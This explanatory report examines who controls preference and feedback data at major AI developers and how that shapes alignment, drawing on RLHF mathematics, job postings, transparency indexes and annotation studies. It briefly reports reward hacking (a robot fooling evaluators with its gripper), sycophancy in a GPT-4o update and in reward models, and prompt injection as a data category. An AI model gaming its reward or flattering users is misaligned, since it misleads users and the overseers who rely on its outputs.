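# Who Owns Preference and Feedback Data at AI Developers, and How That Affects Alignment

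## What feedback data is and what it means to own it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their language models in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model is fluent but awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an order about faith-based organizations and a law on internet gambling. A model that has also gone through the second stage, post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

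Post-training relies on opinions about what a good answer looks like. Feedback data is any recorded judgment of a model's outputs, by a person or another model, that a developer uses to train or evaluate the model. Much of it comes from annotators, who are paid to write, rank or rate answers. (Some papers call them labelers, raters, trainers or tutors.) Many work through a vendor, an outside company that recruits and manages annotators for the developer. Someone has to tell annotators what to look for, choose which of their judgments to keep, and decide how to use them.

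### From one choice to a changed model

The best-known way to use such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described the method for simulated robots and Atari games. A person compares two short stretches of an agent's behavior, and the system infers a reward from the person's choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

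One of the InstructGPT prompts asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Suppose the model drafts two answers. Answer A says nobody can predict the outcome accurately because it depends on the size of the cannonball, the density of the pumpkin, the distance and other factors. Answer B says the pumpkin bursts. An annotator compares them using the annotation guidelines, which are written instructions on what counts as a good or bad answer. The guidelines ask for humility about uncertain facts, so the annotator picks A. That choice is one item of preference data, which is feedback data in which a rater says which of two or more answers is better. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, across about 33,000 prompts.

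No developer can afford to ask an annotator about every answer a model writes during training, so it trains a stand-in. A reward model is a model that learns from preference data to predict how highly an answer would rate. Usually it is itself a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between them:

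$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Say the reward model currently gives the hedging answer 2.0 and the plain answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A 82% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked A, the penalty is $-\ln 0.82$, or about 0.20, and the scores barely change. If the annotator picked B, the penalty is about 1.70 and the scores change roughly four and a half times as much, whether B was an informative surprise or a misclick.

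The formula can also give the same number for different patterns of preference. A prediction of 82% might mean that almost everyone mildly favors A, or that a solid majority loves it and a minority strongly dislikes it. And if annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limit.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT this step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. A penalty keeps the model from straying too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with the ideal solution to this problem, in which the new probability of an answer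 $y$ is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its score:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly training optimizes for the preferences in the data. In the pumpkin example, suppose the model can give only those two answers and starts by giving them equally often. With $\beta = 1$, it ends up hedging 82% of the time, which is as often as the annotators preferred hedging. With $\beta = 2$, it hedges 95% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but it too can exaggerate a preference that was fairly moderate in the data.

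Developers now vary this method. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer often provides the reward signal, meaning any score used to reinforce answers in training. Lambert describes RLHF as the part of post-training today that governs style and the qualities of an answer that are hard to write down.

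### Other kinds of feedback data

Before ranking answers, annotators may write demonstrations, which are example answers for the system to imitate. InstructGPT's first training step used about 13,000 prompts with such answers. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer to a particular task, and either a person or a model can apply it. A model that judges answers in place of an annotator is called an AI rater. AI ratings are cheap and developers use them heavily, but according to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

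Users also supply feedback, mostly by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. They have no guidelines and rarely give a reason. Red-team data records deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, along with judgments of whether they succeeded.

### Four powers

To own feedback data, in the sense that affects how a model turns out, is to hold some or all of these powers:

- to write the rules, meaning the guidelines and rubrics;
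- to accept or reject the data that comes back;
- to decide how the data enters training: which items, in what form, with how much weight;
- to hold up a release because of what the data shows.

One group can hold most of the responsibilities of owning feedback data. For InstructGPT, the researchers wrote the labeling instructions, answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, screened candidate annotators partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, and trained the models. This closeness to the data probably helped them diagnose a training problem. When they shuffled all the comparison pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, memorizing its examples instead of learning a general pattern. This happened because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, and the researchers fixed it by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.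 Someone who had only a file of pairs, with no account of how annotators produced them, would have had a harder time finding the cause.

A larger operation can divide the powers among several groups. A data team might write the guidelines while a vendor's reviewers throw out careless work, a post-training team chooses the mixture, and executives decide on the launch. One group could handle data work (defining, collecting, labeling, checking and documenting data) and another modeling work (designing, training and evaluating models). Two parties can also share a single power. In the vendor contracts that Lambert describes, the buyer and seller agree on the instructions. The data then arrives in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early ones.

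Doing the work, or having a say in it, is weaker than any of these powers. A manager may measure annotator agreement every week but have no authority to decide how much agreement is enough. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who could raise concerns but not veto a launch, felt that an update to its GPT-4o model was slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users in a trial liked it, then began withdrawing it within days because its responses were too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls the launch the wrong decision.

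Legal ownership concerns who may copy, sell or publish a dataset. A company can have full legal title to a dataset without anyone on its staff having the authority to throw out a bad batch. Contracts settle most questions of legal ownership, and Lambert reports that their default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data openly. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents of six model families from five companies and found that only Anthropic, in its early work, had published its preference data. The other companies appear to treat theirs as private property with competitive value.

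### Why it bears on alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. A reward model learns what the labels reward, including any errors in them, rather than what people intend. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the object and the camera. This looked like a grasp to the human evaluators, so the robot got its reward.

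The pumpkin answer is a milder version. InstructGPT really did respond that nobody could accurately predict the result, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility. They did not test this by changing the instruction and retraining. If they were right, the annotators correctly followed a rule whose effect the researchers had not foreseen.

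More recent reward models can err the other way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a standard ranking, and found that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an admission of doubt. Some of the newer models also scored long answers lower, enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had apparently overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the known bias toward length.

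Good written rules do not guarantee good feedback data either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a preference label records which answer won but not why. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models explicitly discourages sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. In the paper, Google's Gemma model judged answers using that constitution, yet a reward model fitted to its judgments still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The constitution's writers could not have discovered this without access to the labels or the reward model.

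A reasonable objection is that if people simply like agreement, moving the data from one team to another won't remove the bias. Shapira and colleagues lean this way. They used public reward models to score replies that either agreed with or corrected a user's false belief, and on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, agreement got the higher average score. They think removing this bias at the source is often infeasible, so they propose correcting the reward instead. But that correction still requires the third power, because someone has to know that the bias is there and have the authority to change the reward.

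Some errors come from the reward signals a developer builds, not from human nature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward signal built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, but the habit also grew in training samples where the setting was off. OpenAI removed the signal, but by the time it found the cause, its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training. This habit was mostly harmless, but a reward signal could spread a less visible behavior in the same way. How long that behavior lasted would depend on whether anyone could connect it to the signal and had the authority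 to act.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Ethnographies give the closest view of how people use these powers day to day. A researcher watches or interviews people at work and records how they make decisions, including details that organization charts omit, such as whose complaint gets a guideline rewritten or whether annotators ever hear back. But an ethnography covers few workplaces, and only those that let the researcher in or whose staff agree to talk. It also can't show that a different arrangement would have produced a different model.

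Annotator studies measure the labels themselves, typically by giving the same items to several people, or the same people different instructions. They often report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same item the same label, sometimes corrected for chance. In a small study by Ouyang and colleagues, the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had taken no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement is an uncertain guide to quality, since annotators can share a mistake and the unscreened group here agreed more often. These studies can show that changing the wording of the instructions or the people labeling changes the labels. The effect on a model's behavior is a guess unless someone trains a model on each version, and the studies seldom report who had the authority to change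 the wording.

The public depends almost entirely on company disclosures, such as papers, post-mortems and job descriptions, to learn what happens between the delivery of data and the release of a model. These can be precise, and they come from people who were there, but the company chooses what to include. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each of the six model families and graded the answers found in their documents from 0 to 4. Three families had detailed documentation for their early versions, but in all three it later became less detailed or stopped. For half of the six families, no document states who chose the objectives. A job description shows what a company planned for a role, which may differ from the authority the person in it ends up with. Post-mortems mostly follow failures that users noticed, so launches that went well or had unnoticed problems leave no such record. Even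 a candid post-mortem can omit the question of ownership. OpenAI's account of the goblins gives the share of affected datasets to a decimal place but does not identify the team that designed the reward.

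## Who does the data work at the leading AI developers

For OpenAI and Anthropic, job advertisements are the most specific public evidence of who holds the four powers. They show fairly clearly who writes the instructions for annotators and who checks the labels, but they are vague about who decides how the labels are used in training. None gives a data team the authority to stop a release. For Google DeepMind, the evidence concerns procedures more than jobs.

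Job advertisements describe planned duties, which may differ from the work people end up doing. Companies also write them to attract applicants, so a promise that someone will "own" a process may exaggerate how much that person gets to decide.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's Human Data team gathers feedback from annotators, models that generate data, and the company's products. Its program managers work between the researchers who need data and the vendors and annotators who supply it. According to OpenAI's job posting *Program Manager, Human Data*, which was online in August 2026, they "gather requirements, write instructions, define success criteria, and calibrate the AI trainers." Calibrating trainers, or annotators, means bringing their judgments into line with a common standard. The managers also inspect the labels and give the annotators feedback.

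Program managers formally write the rules, but how much they decide depends on how detailed the researchers' requirements are. Suppose researchers ask for data that will make a model more honest about uncertainty. The program manager could tell annotators to prefer answers that acknowledge uncertainty, or could add an exception for doubts that make no practical difference. Annotators would choose the hedging answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin under the first instruction, but the exception would lead them to choose the answer that says the pumpkin bursts. The researchers share the decision if they read the draft instructions and argue about them, but the program manager makes it alone if they see only the finished labels.

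OpenAI says the ideal candidate has at least one to two years of relevant experience, and treats a background in AI as helpful but not required. These requirements may matter less than they seem to, since most of the job is running projects, the salary is $207,000 to $230,000, and the manager works closely with researchers. But predicting that a sensible instruction will teach a model a bad habit takes some knowledge of training, and even the InstructGPT researchers, who wrote their own instructions, apparently failed to foresee the pumpkin answer. A newcomer could learn this by seeing how models change after training on the labels, but the listed duties, which include reviewing data with researchers, don't mention examining the resulting models.

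The same team employs engineers who, according to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Research*, build the systems for collecting feedback, labeling data and running evaluations. They also turn experimental alignment research into production software, including parts of the model training system, so OpenAI doesn't fully separate data work from modeling work. But the engineers could do all of this without any say over which data a training run includes. In both postings the Human Data team "partners" with researchers on such matters, and neither posting specifies who decides when they disagree.

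OpenAI has declined to fill in the rest. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on whether they had made 100 kinds of information public. OpenAI supplied its own answers about its o3 model, which appear in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models). It wrote "Not disclosed" when asked for:

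- the main sources of its new human-generated data;
- the instructions it gives the people who produce that data;
- their pay, location and labor protections;
- the internal organization of the employees who develop and deploy the model.

In the same answers, OpenAI does name a body that reviews models before release, its Safety Advisory Group. The group looked at o3's evaluation results and decided that the model fell below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks. None of those categories includes sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update.

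### Anthropic

Anthropic has advertised for a *Data Operations Manager*, a job much like OpenAI's program manager. In the posting, which had closed by September 2025, the manager belongs to a Human Data Operations team and serves several research groups. The manager turns researchers' needs into project specifications, writes labeling instructions, reviews the data, sets up quality controls and deals with vendors day to day.

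Two Anthropic postings from January 2026 describe broader jobs, each covering one kind of data. *Data Operations Manager, Computer Use & Tool Use* covers data for teaching Claude to operate computers and software. *Research Operations & Strategy Lead, Coding & Cybersecurity Data* covers programming and security data. Anthropic wants each hire to "own the entire data pipeline from requirements to production" while working with research leaders. Both jobs require at least three years' experience, proficiency in Python and an understanding of model training and evaluation. Anthropic requires much more technical knowledge for these jobs than OpenAI does for its program managers, though the jobs are not identical.

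The computer-use manager also collects adversarial data, including examples of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack a model that reads it. One person is therefore responsible for data that makes Claude more capable and data that makes it harder to attack. This helps because whoever collects examples of Claude using a browser will know where an attacker might hide instructions. But if time runs short, the same person may have to choose which kind of data to finish. Anthropic asks for someone who can balance "research velocity with rigorous evaluation standards."

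Training the reward model is a separate job. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Training*, also from January 2026, the engineer will "own the end-to-end engineering of reward model training," from receiving data to evaluating and deploying the model. The duties include building pipelines for "collecting, processing, and incorporating human feedback," which overlaps with the data managers' work.

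Suppose a vendor delivers 10,000 comparisons of computer code. They pass the data manager's checks, but when the engineer adds them to the training set, the reward model gets worse at judging code. The data manager owns the pipeline as far as production, and the engineer owns the engineering after the data arrives, so either could plausibly claim the right to drop the batch. A research lead might decide, or the two might talk it over, but the postings don't show who has the final say.

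In these advertisements, "own" seems to mean being responsible for getting something built and keeping it running. A person can have that responsibility while a researcher makes the final decision about what the model learns from. The advertised salaries are weak evidence of seniority. Anthropic offered $250,000 to $365,000 for the two specialized data jobs and $350,000 to $500,000 for the reward model engineer. The gap may reflect only the high market pay for engineers, but a data manager who wanted to reject a batch over an engineer's objections might well be junior to that engineer.

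### Google DeepMind

DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, worked with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and advocacy groups, to set rules for what the nonprofit calls data enrichment. The term covers labeling, rating and other human work that prepares data for AI models. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which contains the company's answers about Gemini 2.5, Google lists five steps for anyone running such a project:

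- choose a suitable way of paying workers, and pay all of them above the local living wage;
- design and run a pilot before the full project;
- identify appropriate workers for the task;
- give them verified instructions or training materials;
- set up clear and regular communication with them.

Research teams at DeepMind set up the projects. Before the company had common guidelines, they mostly worked out good practice themselves, with individual advice from one senior researcher. DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team then led an effort to create those guidelines and a central ethics review for new projects. The process resembles an institutional review board's review before a study with human participants. *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, names the team behind the process but not the person or committee that approves each project.

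Some researchers worried at first that following the guidelines, which put a pilot and a review before any usable data, would cost too much and take too long. The Responsible Development and Innovation team and DeepMind's leadership replied that the process would save time overall, because researchers would no longer have to answer questions outside their expertise and clearer instructions would mean fewer projects to repeat. Teams that used the guidelines early on were generally positive, and some asked for more examples and for office hours. The savings are plausible but unproven, since Partnership on AI gives no figures for time, cost or data quality and helped design the process it was assessing.

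The review affects feedback data mainly through the instructions. A pilot can reveal that annotators read a guideline in two different ways before the company pays for thousands of labels. The Partnership on AI and DeepMind also recommended that researchers keep in regular contact with annotators and rehire the same people for similar projects. This proved harder than expected, because some labeling platforms offered few ways to send messages and privacy restrictions made it hard to find the same workers again. Even the researcher in charge of a project could be unable to ask an annotator why one answer was better than another.

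Google is more specific about who approves releases. In its answers for the transparency index, it describes "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" who assess evaluation results, risks and the measures taken against them before deciding whether to launch. It names no individuals or committee there, and the scorers gave it no credit for disclosing how it organizes its staff.

This table gives the closest thing to a named owner for each power.

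| Developer | Power | Named owner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Write the rules | Program managers on the Human Data team, using requirements they gather | OpenAI, program manager posting |
| OpenAI | Accept or reject data | Program managers assess labels; final say not disclosed | OpenAI, program manager posting |
| OpenAI | Decide how data enters training | Human Data and research teams together; final say not disclosed | OpenAI, engineer posting |
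| OpenAI | Hold up a release | No data role in the postings; the Safety Advisory Group reviews severe risks | Stanford CRFM, OpenAI's answers |
| Anthropic | Write the rules | Data operations managers, with researchers | Anthropic, data operations posting |
| Anthropic | Accept or reject data | Data operations managers run quality control; final say not disclosed | Anthropic, computer-use posting |
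| Anthropic | Decide how data enters training | Engineers own reward model engineering; who chooses the data is not disclosed | Anthropic, reward model posting |
| Anthropic | Hold up a release | No data role in the postings | Anthropic, computer-use posting |
| Google DeepMind | Write the rules | Research teams, following company guidelines | Partnership on AI |
| Google DeepMind | Accept or reject data | Not disclosed | Chalkidis |
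| Google DeepMind | Decide how data enters training | Not disclosed | Chalkidis |
| Google DeepMind | Hold up a release | Executive reviewers, not named individually | Stanford CRFM, Google's answers |

### What the technical documents add

Job postings are an odd place to look for this information, and one might expect the companies' technical papers to be more helpful. Chalkidis searched the papers, reports and system cards (safety and performance documents that accompany a new model) for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The survey's ten questions were:

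1. What objectives should the models align with?
2. Who decided on those objectives?
3. Which objective takes priority when two conflict?
4. How does the developer design the annotation process?
5. How does it hire, select and prepare annotators?
6. How does it choose the prompts?
7. Does it filter the preference data?
8. How much preference data does it collect?
9. How does it use the data to fine-tune models?
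10. Does it publish the data?

Only the second of the ten questions is directly about authority, so a developer could answer the other nine in full and still leave outsiders unsure who was in charge. None of the ten is about the decision to release a model.

Developers are most open about the format of annotation. For Llama 2, for example, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Anthropic's annotators also recorded how strong their preferences were in the company's early work. The two companies then used this information differently. Anthropic threw out the pairs with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Meta used the strength of each preference to set a margin, $m$, which it subtracted from the difference between the two scores when calculating the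 training penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = -\ln \sigma(r_A - r_B - m)$$

In the earlier example, the hedging answer scores 2.0 and the plain answer 0.5. If the annotator chose the hedging answer, the penalty without a margin is about 0.20. If the annotator called it significantly better and that grade carries a margin of 1, the penalty rises to about 0.47, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the annotator preferred it only very slightly, Meta's method would still use the pair, with little or no margin, whereas Anthropic's would discard it. Whoever made this choice decided how much a mild preference would count. Both companies described what they did, so Chalkidis could report it, but the survey doesn't identify the person or team behind either decision.

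The documents contain much less about who sets the objectives. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that their own preferences shaped the model. Anthropic's researchers argued in 2022 that researchers alone should not decide such questions, and they mostly let annotators interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit." By leaving the rules loose, they gave annotators some of the power to write them. Google's Gemini 1.5 report names the Responsible Development and Innovation team and a Responsibility and Safety Council as reviewers of the model, but describes no clear role for them in choosing its objectives. Chalkidis found nothing on the question for Llama, Gemma or Qwen.

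According to the survey, development teams most likely choose the objectives on behalf of their companies. They also borrow objectives from competitors. All six families aim to be some version of helpful, harmless and truthful, a formula from a 2021 paper by researchers at Anthropic, who said they chose it partly because it was simple and memorable.

Most information about annotators is old. OpenAI reported hiring 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and Meta described testing the reading, writing and judgment of people who wrote demonstrations for Llama 2. Anthropic at first recruited the most prolific workers on a crowdsourcing site and did not screen them for agreement. For Claude 3, in 2024, it reported only that data work platforms were responsible for engaging and managing the workers. This shows that part of the work of preparing annotators had moved outside the company.

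Filtering, the step where someone can reject data, is among the least documented. Meta had experienced content managers approve annotations for Llama 2, but this seems to have applied only to demonstrations. For Llama 3, it removed answers with problems such as too many emojis or apologies, but Chalkidis could not tell whether the preference data was cleaned the same way. The Gemini, Gemma and Qwen documents contained no information about filtering.

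InstructGPT's documentation included its labeling guidelines, but the reports for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not disclose whether or how the companies used human-collected preference data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Google released Gemini 2.5's documentation so late that British lawmakers complained.

Secrecy between competitors is one explanation for the decline in detail. Chalkidis puts more weight on three others: companies now write mainly about reasoning and new capabilities, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and they increasingly rely on data that models generate. Ownership still matters when models generate the data, because someone has to tell an AI rater what to prefer and decide whether its ratings are good enough to use.

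One person made these judgments from public documents, and another might have graded vague statements more generously. The survey also includes no models released after 2025. But the transparency index, which uses a different method, gives similar results.

### Transparency indexes and disclosure laws

The 2025 edition of the index was the first to include a question about how a developer organizes the employees who build and deploy its main model. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, which sell mostly to businesses, gave an adequate answer. Two scorers independently scored each company on all 100 items and agreed 89.4% of the time before resolving their disagreements.

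Even a good answer might not help much here. To earn the point, a company must supply an organization chart and the number or share of people in each team. The sample answer in the scoring instructions lists managing directors for safety, pretraining and post-training, among others, but doesn't include a data team. A chart like that wouldn't show whether the head of post-training can overrule a data manager who rejects a batch of labels.

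Google argued that it withheld more detail about its human-generated data because precise information about training data would help attackers reconstruct or manipulate it. This argument has some merit, since an attacker who knew which vendor supplied the labels could try to get a job there. It is a weaker reason for withholding which team inside Google approves the labels. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources that go into a model, including data and labor, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Wan and colleagues conclude that copyright lawsuits and competition encourage secrecy but cannot explain so wide a range of scores, which suggests that companies can choose how much to disclose.

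Anthropic did not submit answers for 2025, so the index team assembled them from public documents. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, which lists labeling services, paid contractors, users who opted in and the work of Anthropic's own staff among the sources of its training data. The list identifies types of supplier but not who accepts the data.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of this fall is probably due to changes in the test, because 55 of the 100 items were new and several others were made stricter. The drop in participation is a better sign of declining openness. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

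Legislation now requires some disclosure, but mostly about where data comes from. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In a training-data disclosure form for Gemini, Google (2026) describes what its web crawlers are for and gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro. Under California's training-data law, AB 2013, developers of generative AI must disclose the sources or owners of their datasets and the types of any labels in the data. "Owners" here means legal owners, so a company could comply by reporting that it bought preference rankings from a vendor, without identifying the employee who wrote the guidelines or the one who decided that the rankings were good enough.

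Regulators may eventually learn more than the public does. The nonprofit Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor private disclosure. A regulator could learn from a private filing who approves the labels, but the filing would not help an annotator who wants to report a bad guideline or an outside researcher trying to work out why a model behaves as it does.

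## A separate data team or researchers who collect their own data

A developer can have the researchers who train its models collect feedback data, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or give the job to data specialists. Job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic describe an arrangement in between, in which data managers write the instructions and researchers specify what they need. This division of work determines how much the people training a model know about how its labels were produced.

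### Credit and careers favor modeling work

One worry about leaving data to researchers is that most of them would rather work on models. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for fields such as medicine, farming and wildlife conservation. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The title quotes one of them, who worked on health care in India. Interviewees described data work as slow, hard to track and under pressure from deadlines. New models led to publications, which helped people get jobs. University courses relied on small, clean datasets, so graduates had little practice in collecting their own.

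The researchers, all at Google, use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes a series of worsening effects later in a project. The project ends up with technical debt, meaning shortcuts that someone has to fix later. In one case, a team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed the predicted locations, and the team then learned that its data left out most past attacks. By that point, a wrong prediction could draw scarce patrols to one area and leave another open to poachers.

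Of the 53 interviewees, 92% had met at least one cascade and 45.3% had met two or more in a given project. The paper identifies four causes, and some people reported several:

- Contact with an unpredictable physical world (54.7%). Teams trained models on clean data, and then the weather moved a traffic camera or dust settled on a lens.
- Too little knowledge of the subject (43.4%). Developers corrected or discarded data in fields they did not understand, and often consulted experts only after a model failed.
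- Conflicting rewards (32.1%). Nurses, patrollers and farmers had to collect data on top of their usual jobs. One community health worker lost interest because careful records earned the same salary as careless ones.
- Poor documentation between organizations (20.8%). A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed its format without understanding the context.

These figures come from the interviewees' own accounts, and almost all the interviewees were engineers, founders or researchers. The nurses and patrollers might have explained the bad data differently. The paper also doesn't compare separate data teams with researchers who do everything themselves. The teams with the fewest cascades ran their models often, worked closely with subject experts and data collectors, kept clear records and monitored new data as it arrived. Clearly assigned roles also helped.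 Either a separate data team or researchers willing to put in the work could do all of this.

In *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a shorter account of the work, Sambasivan (2021) suggests that employers should reward people for collecting, labeling, cleaning and maintaining data. Creating a data team is another way to address the same problem, since its members' careers would depend on the data being good. But it could make things worse if the company pays the team less and promotes people from elsewhere.

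Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *The Grind for Good Data*, asked each of 19 practitioners from 13 organizations to lay out the steps of building a dataset for a real product. Their projects included reading medical documents, finding defects in mobile phones and detecting hate speech. No two people used the same strategy, but they agreed that they had to repeat the steps many times, check data by hand and rely heavily on the annotators. They struggled to get consistent results from different kinds of data workers. They also relied partly on intuition, gained through experience, to know which data would improve a model.

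That last point is a good argument for keeping researchers involved. If a researcher can't fully explain what makes an example useful, a data manager working only from written requirements will miss some of it. But Cha and colleagues recommend constant, quick communication between annotators and project managers, and a project manager doesn't have to be a researcher.

### How far this applies to feedback data

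Neither group of researchers studied feedback data for language models. Only five of the 53 people in the data cascades study worked on language, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often such problems occur at OpenAI or Anthropic. But some of the causes seem likely to apply there too.

Lack of subject knowledge is probably the problem that applies most directly to preference data. An annotator who can't read a program can't reliably judge which of two programs is better, and a researcher who understands reinforcement learning may know nothing about medicine. This is a reason to hire experts, whichever team they join. Poor documentation should matter too. If nobody records which version of the guidelines each annotator followed, a later team can't tell whether a change in the labels came from the model or from the instructions.

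The physical world matters less for a language model, which has no camera. Its feedback data can still go out of date, because training changes the model and old comparisons are then between answers it no longer gives.

The findings on rewards are harder to apply. Annotators for language models are paid to annotate, so they don't have to choose between filling out a form and caring for a patient. They may still gain by working fast, which can lead them to judge answers badly. Conflicting rewards also caused cascades for 57.1% of the interviewees in Africa but only 12.5% (two people) in the United States. AI companies now pay data managers well and know that feedback data is valuable, so the gap in status may be smaller than it was in 2020.

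### OpenAI's two attempts at summarization

Two OpenAI papers that share six authors are the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) planned to train GPT-2 on human choices, including choices between summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They bought the labels from Scale AI, a data-labeling vendor. OpenAI's software sent Scale a text with four possible summaries, and Scale sent back the number of the best one.

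The researchers explained the task with short instructions and about 100 examples that they had labeled themselves. Scale handled quality control. It had a few trusted annotators answer benchmark questions, mixed these in with the real ones, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Customers couldn't see the details of this process.

After training on 60,000 human choices, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the original, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They liked summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the text slightly better than the model's.

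The instructions explain part of this. They told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each source and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. But the instructions don't explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the annotators were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. They suspected that some annotators were looking for copied text because that is a fast way to check accuracy.

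OpenAI also made the problem harder to catch by collecting labels continuously while the model trained. By the time Scale identified a careless annotator, some of that person's labels could already have gone into the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run ended.

The following year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again and worked much more closely with their annotators. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few annotators and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

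After that, annotators could still ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher by video. Between 10 and 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could check annotators against one another. The researchers occasionally did the same comparisons themselves to see whether the annotators still agreed with them.

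### What the agreement figures can show

Agreement between researchers and annotators was 38% in 2019, on Reddit summaries, and 77% in 2020. That looks like a doubling, but the tasks were different. An annotator choosing at random among four summaries would agree with a researcher 25% of the time, and one choosing between two would agree 50% of the time. A rough correction is to ask how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

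$$\text{adjusted agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

For 2019 this gives $(0.38 - 0.25)/0.75$, or about 0.17. For 2020 it gives $(0.77 - 0.50)/0.50$, or 0.54.

| Pair of raters | 2019 observed | 2019 adjusted | 2020 observed | 2020 adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and annotator | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
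| Two annotators | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |

(The 2019 figures come from the table in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% for researchers and annotators, which is the table's figure for two annotators.)

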